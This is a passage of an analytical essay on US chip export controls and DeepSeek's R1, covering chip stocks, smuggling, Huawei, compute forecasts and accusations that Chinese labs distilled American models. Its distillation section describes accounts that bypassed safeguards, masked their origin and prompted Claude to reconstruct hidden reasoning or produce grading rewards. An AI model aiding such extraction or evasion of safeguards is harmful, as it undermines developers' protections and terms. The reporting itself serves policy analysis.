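### Whether officials had planned for a few tens of thousands of chips

After R1, Amodei argued that nobody had meant the controls to keep "a few tens of thousands of chips" out of China. If he was right, R1 does not count against the controls, since DeepSeek had trained V3 on about two thousand chips.

This is wrong as a description of the law. The rules required a licence for every chip above the limits, even in small quantities. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2023), called the requirements "PRC-wide" in its summary of the 2023 rules, meaning they covered all of the People's Republic of China.

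The history of the H800 also counts against him. Officials had not expected Nvidia to sell China something nearly as good as the H100. RAND reports that the Commerce Department realized its mistake within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it. The correction included a new limit on "performance density", a chip's processing power relative to its size. Officials said the limit would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. They would probably not have added it if they had been content for China to have tens of thousands of such chips.

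Amodei may have been thinking of smuggling rather than lawful sales. His next sentences are about how much trade anyone can hide. He thought hiding $1 billion was possible, $10 billion hard, and $100 billion harder still. Any sensible official would expect some chips to get through, so his point about which leaks matter is reasonable, but officials did not say in any of the statements from 2022 to 2024 described above how many chips the United States could tolerate.

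### The argument for chip denial

The case for keeping chips from China has four premises:

1. How capable an AI model is depends heavily on computing power.
2. China can't make enough chips of comparable quality itself.
3. Controls can keep its supply of foreign chips below what it needs.
4. The lead that results is worth having.

R1 bears mainly on the first and third. Brookings attacked the first by arguing that a shortage of chips can be an advantage. Engineers with almost unlimited computing power have little reason to use it carefully. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not "brute-force" their way to a good model, so they looked for better methods. Once China also makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the methods. On this view, the United States should try to advance faster than China instead of trying to slow it down.

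DeepSeek's engineering gives some support to the argument that chip controls spurred Chinese innovation. The H800 had a slow interconnect because of the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek worked hard to keep its chips busy while data moved between them. It would have had less need to do so with H100s. But a workaround like this mostly recovers performance lost to the restriction. If the method also helps on better chips, American companies can read DeepSeek's paper and use it too.

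RAND gave three replies to the scarcity argument:

- American companies also work constantly on efficiency, for example when they build small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- A shortage of chips limits the experiments through which researchers find better methods.
- If having less computing power made for better research, small start-ups would lead the field, when in fact the leaders are companies that have spent more than $500 million on chips.

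The start-up comparison is a little unfair to Brookings, whose argument requires only that scarcity help a company that already has a good team and several thousand chips. V3's cost weakens that argument more. It was roughly in line with the existing trend, so there is little extra efficiency to attribute to scarcity.

Amodei answered that DeepSeek had not been very short of chips. He guessed that its reported 50,000 Hopper chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and he credited its innovations to talented engineers. This rebuts the Brookings argument, but if DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies in January 2025, then more than two years of controls had not constrained it much. Yet three weeks earlier, Amodei and Pottinger had written that the controls appeared to be effective.

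Lin and Heim argued nearly the opposite, quoting Liang's remark that the embargo on high-end chips was DeepSeek's main constraint. Each description could be true of a different period. DeepSeek may have had enough chips for V3 and R1 but too few for the larger models it wanted to build next, and Amodei expected the difference in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of clusters. If so, R1 provides almost no evidence about the constraint, because the shortage had not yet affected DeepSeek.

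### China's own chips

On the second premise, RAND found that Huawei's Ascend 910B of 2022 was only 1.2 times as good as the original 910, while leading chip companies were tripling performance with each generation. Amodei quoted his article with Pottinger, which cited the lack of any noteworthy cluster of Ascend chips outside China as a sign that Huawei could not even meet demand at home.

A critic could reply that Huawei had found a way around the limits of China's factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, made at least hundreds of thousands of restricted chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) for it. That was a failure of enforcement, and it supports the premise about China's own factories, since Huawei would not have gone to TSMC if they had been good enough.

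Later evidence has mostly favored the premise too. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia chips for training after persistent technical problems. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper on competition with China, cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which projected that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

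Those percentages compare Huawei with everything Nvidia sells worldwide. A Chinese company needs only a small part of that amount to match one American company. The figures therefore suggest that Huawei can't equip a Chinese AI industry as large as the American one, but it might equip one or two leading companies if its chips are good enough for training.

### DeepSeek's chips and where they came from

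Whether controls can limit China's supply depends on how companies like DeepSeek got their chips. The count of 50,000 Hopper chips comes from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis. If their figures for the H100 and H800 are right, and H20s make up the rest, DeepSeek and its parent fund had roughly the following:

| Chip | Reported number | Legal position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | More than 10,000 | Bought before the first controls |
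| H800 | About 10,000 | Lawful until October 2023 |
| H100 | About 10,000 | Never lawful to sell to China |
| H20 | About 30,000 | Lawful until April 2025 |

Amodei concluded that if DeepSeek had any H100s, someone must have smuggled them. Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's advances fully complied with the controls. Nobody outside DeepSeek has published an inventory of its chips, so it remains an allegation that DeepSeek had H100s. DeepSeek reported using only H800s for V3.

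Amodei took the mixture as evidence that the controls were working, since a company with free choice would have bought only H100s. This is a fair inference, and one can put a rough number on it. The H800 has about the same processing power as the H100, and the H20 is 6.7 times worse. So the Hopper chips in the table were worth:

10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 ÷ 6.7) ≈ 24,500 H100s

Without export controls, DeepSeek could have had about twice the processing power from the same number of chips. The H100s it may have had illegally would make up a fifth of its Hopper chips but provide about two fifths of their processing power.

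A factor of two is a real handicap, but nowhere near enough to keep a company years behind.

### Why R1 was a test of the 2022 rules

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China for the first year of the controls because of a mistake in the first rule. Defenders of chip denial therefore argue that R1 shows only how much that rule let through. RAND wrote that if the Commerce Department had banned the H800 earlier, DeepSeek would have faced "greater difficulty" and had to use H20s.

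Greater difficulty is the right phrase, because an earlier ban probably would not have stopped V3. The training took 2.8 million H800-hours. On the much slower H20 the same arithmetic would take:

2.8 million × 6.7 ≈ 18.8 million chip-hours

Training V3 on 30,000 H20s would have taken about 26 days. DeepSeek could even have used the A100s it owned before there were any controls. If the H100 is about three times as fast as the A100, as Aschenbrenner estimated, 10,000 A100s would have needed about five weeks. The actual time would have been longer, perhaps twice as long, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly in a compact number format that the A100 does not support.

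These estimates cover only the final run, and DeepSeek also needed chips for research. Fewer chips would have meant fewer experiments and possibly a worse model. But V3 was small enough that no rule introduced in October 2022 could have put it out of DeepSeek's reach. The gap in the 2022 rule made R1 easier to build, but the strong version of the case would have failed even if the United States had closed that gap. To prevent that, it would have had to act before High-Flyer bought its A100s.

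### Amodei's forecast of two worlds

The fourth premise, that a lead is worth having, depends on what AI will be able to do. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was certain that several American companies would have the chips, and thought the important question was whether China would too.

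If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", with both the United States and China having what he called "countries of geniuses in a datacenter". Even if their AI was equally good, he thought China might direct more of its talent, money and attention to military uses, which, combined with its larger industrial base, could give it a commanding lead in everything. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, because only the United States and its allies would have such systems. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

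Amodei said only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China. He argued that smuggling 50,000 chips did not show that anyone could smuggle a million, which would cost far more and take up a lot of space. He said he wanted to deny China military dominance, but that everyone should share in AI's scientific and medical benefits.

R1 hardly touches this forecast. A company that trains a good model on 2,048 chips has not shown that it could build a far better one without a million. The forecast is open to a different objection: it treats the need for chips as a threshold, although Amodei's own account of falling costs makes it a moving one. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI falls fourfold a year, a country with a quarter of the chips gets there a year later. More generally:

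delay in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly fall in the computing needed)

This assumes that both countries know the same methods and use their chips the same way. The table shows the delay for two chip advantages, at Amodei's rate and at a faster one.

| American advantage in computing power | Delay if needs fall 4-fold a year | Delay if needs fall 10-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
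| 2.5-fold | 8 months | 5 months |
| 11-fold | 21 months | 12 months |

The 2.5-fold row is Amodei's guess about DeepSeek and the major American companies. Eight months is close to the 7 to 10 months by which he thought V3 trailed American models. The match may be luck, since the inputs are rough, but it shows how the weak version could be true in January 2025 without R1 surprising anyone.

On this model, a chip advantage delays China's catching up, and the delay gets shorter as methods improve faster. A "unipolar" world would last only until China could catch up with its smaller stock of chips, unless the leading country used that time to pull further ahead. Amodei's case for a lasting lead depends on that possibility. His forecast runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge it.

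### Chip supply after January 2025

American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times since R1. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, as Amodei and RAND had wanted. In May it withdrew the AI diffusion framework before companies had to comply with it. In July it told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all, and in August it agreed to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 is a Hopper chip with the processing power of an H100 and more memory, so it is better than any chip the rules had allowed since October 2022.

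These reversals make later Chinese models harder to use as evidence about whether denying China chips works. If a Chinese company catches up after the United States has agreed to sell it H200s, its success doesn't show that refusing to sell them would have failed.

Some Chinese companies also obtained chips illegally. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. Anthropic's paper also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American companies may not sell to China. The latest model in May 2026 was presumably V4, which CAISI had placed about eight months behind the American leaders.

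On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators pressed him about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is also investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

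His admission confirms that smuggling happens, and the Supermicro case gives some idea of the scale. Patel and colleagues valued DeepSeek's servers at $1.6 billion for 50,000 chips, or $32,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 78,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer and more expensive. So a single alleged operation was larger than DeepSeek's reported stock of Hopper chips. It was still far short of a million chips, and the authorities noticed it, which fits Amodei's view that large-scale smuggling is hard to hide.

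Amodei's argument about physical bulk does not apply to chips that never enter China. Brookings pointed out in January 2025 that a company can use a chip without possessing it. According to Anthropic's paper, the *Financial Times* has since reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is generally lawful, because the controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was still complaining about Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking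 Committee*).

All this evasion counts against the strong version in practice, but it is some of the best evidence for the weak one. Companies would not break the law or move their training abroad if Chinese chips were just as good. DeepSeek also says in its paper on V3.2, a model from December 2025, that the model has narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. R1's poor score on obscure facts had suggested the same thing.

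### Anthropic's paper on 2028

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic published the fullest recent defense of chip denial. It argued that the controls have been "incredibly successful" and that Chinese companies have stayed close because of their talent, their evasion of the controls, and their distillation of American models. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and said that if the United States closed off both the chips and the distillation, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

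The paper describes two possibilities for 2028. In one, American models are one to two years ahead, and China doesn't match their abilities until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the rules, and Chinese models are a few months behind while China puts them to use faster. Anthropic thinks a close race would also be bad for safety, because companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions.

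Anthropic supports the first scenario by estimating that America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it strengthened the restrictions. Under the formula above, that advantage gives a delay of 21 months at Amodei's rate, which is within Anthropic's range. The paper also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge".

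This is a much weaker claim than the one R1 refuted. Anthropic says only that tighter controls could turn a lead of several months into one of a year or two, not that controls can keep China from building today's best models. Part of the forecast also no longer depends on chips. In January 2025 Amodei declined to take a position on reports of distillation and called chip controls the most important determinant of which world would result. By May 2026 his company was naming distillation alongside chips as a main reason China was so close behind. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, tighter chip controls alone would gain less than 21 months, although Anthropic argues that distillation also needs considerable computing power.

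Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Its account of the present also makes the controls hard to judge, because under it a wide gap would be evidence that they work and a narrow one is evidence that people are evading them. The estimate of 12 to 24 months is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If the United States closed the loopholes in the controls and Chinese models were still only six months behind in 2028, the argument would be seriously weakened.

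### Kaplan's figures on training compute

Another Anthropic publication complicates the first premise, that capability depends on computing power. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which compares ways of measuring AI progress so that companies can agree on when to slow down. It is not about China, but Kaplan (2026) stated that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years, and that the total computing power used to train a model was therefore a poor guide to how good it is. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported these claims in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

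His colleague Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan thought a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than that in a single training run.

That is about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3. At the rate at which V3 was trained, such a run would take about 81 million H800-hours. The Hopper chips that DeepSeek reportedly had in January 2025, equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, could do it in four and a half months. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about five weeks.

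So training a frontier model in 2026 did not necessarily take millions of chips. If Chinese companies knew the same methods, they could have trained many of that year's Claude models with as many chips as Amodei thought could be smuggled. In May, Anthropic's paper had argued that most of the gains in AI over more than a decade had come "from simply using more" computing power. Kaplan's statement covers a shorter period, so it does not strictly contradict the paper, but the two support quite different policies.

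The word "most" allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN worried that if a good model needs so little computing power, any international agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters will be hard to enforce. The same worry applies to chip controls.

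Kaplan also wrote that computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for producing synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. The argument for denial then depends more on the chips needed for research, since a country may need very many chips to find out how to train a model, even if it needs few to train one afterwards.

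Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, taken from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With equal labour, a country with 11 times as much research computing power would improve its algorithms about 2.9 times as fast (11^0.45). Tadepalli used the formula to argue that growth in research computing explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that AI's own contribution accounts for less than half of it. The 2.9 figure is only an illustration, because the exponents are assumptions and the elevenfold estimate covers all computing power, not just the share used for research. But it shows how chips could still matter a great deal even if Kaplan is right about algorithms.

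The effect of denying China chips depends on whether methods spread. If Chinese companies have to make their own discoveries, a shortage of chips slows them down year after year. If they can learn the methods from papers, departing employees or the outputs of American models, they can skip much of the research and need only enough chips for the final training run. R1 is at least partly an example of the second case, because OpenAI had already shown that reasoning training worked.

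### What is left of each version

R1 refuted the strong version of the case as it applied to the controls that existed. The United States had restricted advanced chips for more than two years, and a Chinese company still came within a few months of the best public American models. DeepSeek got its chips because the H800 was legal for a year, but it could probably have trained V3 without them. The strong version also fails for the tighter rules of late 2023, since Chinese developers were still only four to nine months behind in 2025 and 2026. Defenders can correctly say that nobody has tried controls without gaps, but advocates in 2024 were describing the real controls, which had gaps.

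R1 did not test the weak version, and later evidence supports it. Chinese companies report that they are short of chips, work hard to get American ones, and had trouble replacing them with Huawei's. It is much less certain how much delay the controls have caused. Comparing DeepSeek's chips with an equal number of H100s suggests a twofold difference in computing power, which would mean a delay of about six months at Amodei's rate. Kaplan's account gives a reason to expect shorter delays where methods spread more easily.

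The deployment version has the least evidence for or against it. R1's scores do not show how many people DeepSeek could serve, and Lin and Heim had a good reason to worry about the H20, whose fast memory suits the long answers of reasoning models. But R1's open weights make the aim harder to achieve. Anyone outside China with American chips can run the model, so a chip shortage at DeepSeek does not limit how widely the rest of the world uses it. Chip controls can limit only how much AI China runs for its own companies, government and army. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models closed. If that continues, they will have to find the chips to serve foreign customers themselves, and controls on deployment will matter more than they did for R1.

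## Whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models

Building R1 with a small budget and a modest stock of chips would be much less impressive if DeepSeek had taken part of the model from OpenAI. OpenAI raised that possibility nine days after the release. By April 2026 Yusuf Mahmood, a witness before the House committee on China, was stating as fact that DeepSeek had carried out a "distillation attack" to create R1. The public evidence is much weaker than his claim suggests, and it mostly concerns something other than the theft that people had warned about in 2024.

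### Five practices that people call copying

- Training on another model's answers: a developer sends a model many questions through an ordinary account and trains its own model on the replies.
- Training on reasoning traces: the developer collects the model's chains of thought, which show how it reached an answer, including the wrong turns.
- Absorbing text from the open web: people post chatbot answers online, and a developer who downloads much of the web picks them up.
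- Stealing weights or secret methods: a hacker or an insider takes files or know-how that the company never released.
- Reinvention: a developer works out a method for itself, perhaps helped by knowing that somebody else has made it work.

The first two are distillation, which is often legitimate. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) gave the example of Google, which distills its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash. Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and now runs CSET. She was one of the three researchers who had argued in 2023 that Americans overrated Chinese AI.

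Distillation breaks a contract when a customer uses it to build a competing product. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each concluded that Chinese companies violated their terms of service in this way. It is less clear whether this also breaks the law. Toner thought that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. In May 2026 Anthropic suggested that Congress clarify that "distillation attacks are illegal", which suggests that the law was still unclear.

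Stealing secrets from inside a company is a crime. Linwei Ding took confidential files while working at Google, and much of the material concerned the company's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

| Practice | Breaks a contract? | Breaks the law? | Did the 2024 theft claim mean this? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on answers | Yes, if the new model competes | Unsettled | No |
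| Training on reasoning traces | Yes, if the new model competes | Unsettled | No |
| Absorbing web text | Not with the model's developer | Raises copyright questions | No |
| Stealing weights or secret methods | Yes, if an insider does it | Yes | Yes |
| Reinvention | No | No | No, and it counts against the claim |

Aschenbrenner and Altman had both warned about break-ins. Much of the later commentary used their vocabulary for distillation, a different practice. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, is entirely about distillation.

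### The accusation of January 2025

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). In a more guarded statement to Semafor, OpenAI said it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more.

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, went further, telling Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*). Sacks did not describe the evidence, and OpenAI declined to give Nolan any details. Sacks said only that it was "possible" that DeepSeek had stolen intellectual property.

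The most specific allegation came from unnamed people who told Bloomberg that Microsoft's security researchers had seen individuals extract a large amount of data from OpenAI's models in the fall of 2024 (BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Improperly Obtained OpenAI Data* (2025)). The individuals used the API, the paid service through which developers send requests to the models. The researchers believed they might be linked to DeepSeek.

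This is the best of the January evidence because DeepSeek was working on V3 and R1 that fall. But "may be linked" is a weak identification, nobody said how much data was taken, and taking data doesn't show what anyone did with it. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI published account records, sample requests or a comparison between the extracted answers and R1's output. Nolan pointed out that OpenAI would find it hard to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's data.

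In the same week, Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, publicly congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that its paper showed the company had independently found some of the core ideas that led OpenAI to o1. His statement deserves some weight because he knew how o1 worked and had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor. The dates also support it, since DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO, the training algorithm behind R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out.

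Chen's remark and his employer's accusation can both be true, because a company can work out a method by itself and still use answers from a competitor's model to save time.

### What DeepSeek could have taken from o1

OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, so customers could not download its reasoning traces. Nolan suggested that the step-by-step style of o1's visible answers could be enough to help train a rival. That is plausible for some purposes, but a finished solution leaves out most of the abandoned attempts and checking that distinguish a reasoning model from an ordinary one.

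DeepSeek's own results suggest that R1 acquired its reasoning habits through reinforcement learning rather than by copying o1. R1-Zero rechecked its work more and more as reinforcement learning went on, without any worked solutions to imitate. If DeepSeek had first trained the base model on traces from o1, the model should have done much of this rechecking from the start.

DeepSeek's models are also unlikely to have learned o1's reasoning from text on the web. V3's pretraining data ended in July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview. Any OpenAI answers in that data must have come from older models such as GPT-4, which did not reason as o1 does.

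Both arguments rely on DeepSeek's account of its own training, and they cover only R1's reasoning. OpenAI's models could still have helped with everything else, such as writing style, general question answering and the sorting of training data.

### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek gave its main reply in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of its paper. In the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company states that it trained the base model only on "plain web pages and e-books" and used no synthetic data (text that an AI produces for use in training). It acknowledges that some of the pages held "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. It also denies deliberately adding such answers during the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

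The journal's referees had asked about copying too. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told them that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

If these specific denials are true, they rule out the most serious version of the charge. DeepSeek denied using synthetic data in pretraining or OpenAI's reasoning examples in R1. It did not deny training its chatbots on OpenAI's ordinary answers after pretraining, or using OpenAI's models to grade outputs. Some of R1's general examples came from the data DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. If DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, they were probably in that data.

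Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face and one of the referees, said he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories had tried to replicate the work, and their results suggested to him that the method was good enough without those examples. He thought it had become fairly clear that reinforcement learning alone can produce a very strong model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

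Sun's standard is modest, because AI companies rarely publish enough for readers to check what went into a model. DeepSeek did not release its training data with the paper. The replications are better evidence. They can't show what DeepSeek did in 2024, but they remove the main reason for suspicion, which was that a small Chinese company could hardly have built such a model honestly. The replications are also limited, because any recent base model a laboratory starts from has probably been trained on plenty of AI-written text from the web.

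### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create its model. The committee relied heavily on a statement from OpenAI. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had used the models to grade responses and to filter and rework training data. It also thought that some of R1's reasoning patterns and phrasing resembled those of its own models.

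This account was more detailed than anything from January, and parts of it could be true even if DeepSeek's denials are. Grading and filtering, for example, would speed up a developer's work without putting any o1 traces into the model. The statement on extracted reasoning is harder to reconcile with what DeepSeek told the referees, although OpenAI said only that such material can be used for distillation and did not say it had found any in R1. The committee published no underlying records, and its members had been critics of DeepSeek from the start.

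OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026. It said in a memo that accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" had reached its models through third-party services that masked the source of the requests (The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). It also said that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using these methods to train the next generation of R1. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

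Eleven days later Anthropic gave the most detailed account so far. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and the use of software tools |
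| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the total, but its requests are the most relevant to R1. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. When a model's chain of thought is hidden, this gives the copier a plausible reconstruction to train on, though not the original. Other requests had Claude score answers against a checklist so that the scores could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Others had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions into forms that would be safe under Chinese censorship.

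Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through request metadata. It did not publish the metadata, but it explained how it had identified them, which OpenAI and Microsoft had not done in 2025. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's campaign and did not mention R1.

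DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. If each of the 150,000 exchanges had produced a usable example, they would have supplied less than a fifth of a set that size. That is still enough to matter, because R1's first training stage used a few thousand good examples.

In September 2026, the US government accused DeepSeek of distilling American models for R1 itself. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1.

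The agencies' supporting list does not fit R1 very well. It names twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At most three of them (GPT-4, GPT-4o and what the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini") existed when DeepSeek released R1. The others, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out later, a few of them after mid-2025. OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 matched, is not on the list. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the later versions. Their list of abilities that DeepSeek supposedly extracted mostly covers legal work, writing, coaching and agents, and does not mention competition mathematics.

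The agencies called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's bill for such data would not have been large. Suppose that it had bought all 600,000 of R1's reasoning examples from o1, at an invented average of 5,000 tokens each. At OpenAI's price of $60 per million tokens, that comes to:

600,000 × 5,000 × $60 ÷ 1,000,000 = $180,000

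That would add about 3 percent to the $5.9 million for the final runs. The agencies have a better point if "true cost" means what OpenAI spent to build a model worth copying, but companies don't include their competitors' spending in their own accounts.

The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li's (2026) article in the state-run *Global Times*, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry also called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted on the advisory. It was defending the practice at least as much as denying the allegations. Chen and Li were right to complain that the agencies had published no evidence.

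### What Washington and the American companies did

The US government has mostly issued warnings. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill on model theft on 15 April 2026 (The Next Web), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. The bill would have the government assess such theft and keep a public list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

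On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). In his memo, he told departments to share intelligence with American developers, but the memo was not binding and included no sanctions.

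By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to listed firms. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation after the September advisory, according to KEYT. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had still not added any Chinese developer to the list for distillation.

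In October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which had been one way to extract Claude's reasoning. The September advisory recommended that developers quietly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, so that the copied data would be less useful.

### Whether later conduct is evidence about R1

Many writers have applied the 2026 disclosures retroactively to R1. A commentary in Just Security went straight from the excitement over R1 to the February accusations, and concluded that China's apparent efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". This may be true of Chinese AI in 2026, but it is a weak argument about January 2025.

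A company that distilled American models in 2025 is somewhat more likely to have done so in 2024. This evidence is weaker the more common the practice was among other companies, and the agencies accused six of China's leading developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that had copied o1 had a 90 percent chance of facing such accusations by 2026, compared with 60 percent for a company that had not. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so someone who had put the chance that R1 depended on o1 at 50 percent should raise it to 60 percent.

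By then, a follower also had more to gain from copying the results of reasoning training, because the leading American companies had spent far more on it since the crossover point that Amodei described. R1's success had also led investors, customers and officials to expect DeepSeek to keep up.

The Microsoft report is much more directly relevant to R1 than anything from 2026, because it covers the months when DeepSeek was building the model.

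### Dependence or skill

Some commentators described R1 as both a stolen product and proof that China was a formidable independent rival, but each claim weakens the other. If R1 owed most of its ability to OpenAI's outputs, then DeepSeek depended on an American company, and R1 is little evidence of what China could build alone. Distillation can keep a company close behind a competitor but can't by itself put it ahead, because the competitor's model has to exist first. If R1 owed little to OpenAI's outputs, it is good evidence of Chinese skill, and it counts against the view that China would catch up by taking American work.

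Amodei took no position on distillation in his January 2025 essay. But his company, Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that the progress of these Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that people were therefore wrong to treat that progress as proof that chip controls had failed.

Toner takes a middle position. She told the Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that it was probably not the only or even the main reason they kept up. Distillation can supply training data that lets a developer shorten or skip some stages, but it can't produce a whole model. She also called Chinese researchers "genuinely innovative" and warned against making policy on the assumption that their progress came only from theft. Her view is hard to reconcile with the three agencies' view that distillation is the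 "critical core" of Chinese development. The agencies may have had secret information that she lacked, but the published evidence better supports her account.

How DeepSeek built R1 does not change the size of the capability gap, which depends on what the model could do. Dependence on American models would matter if American companies stopped others from distilling them. Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

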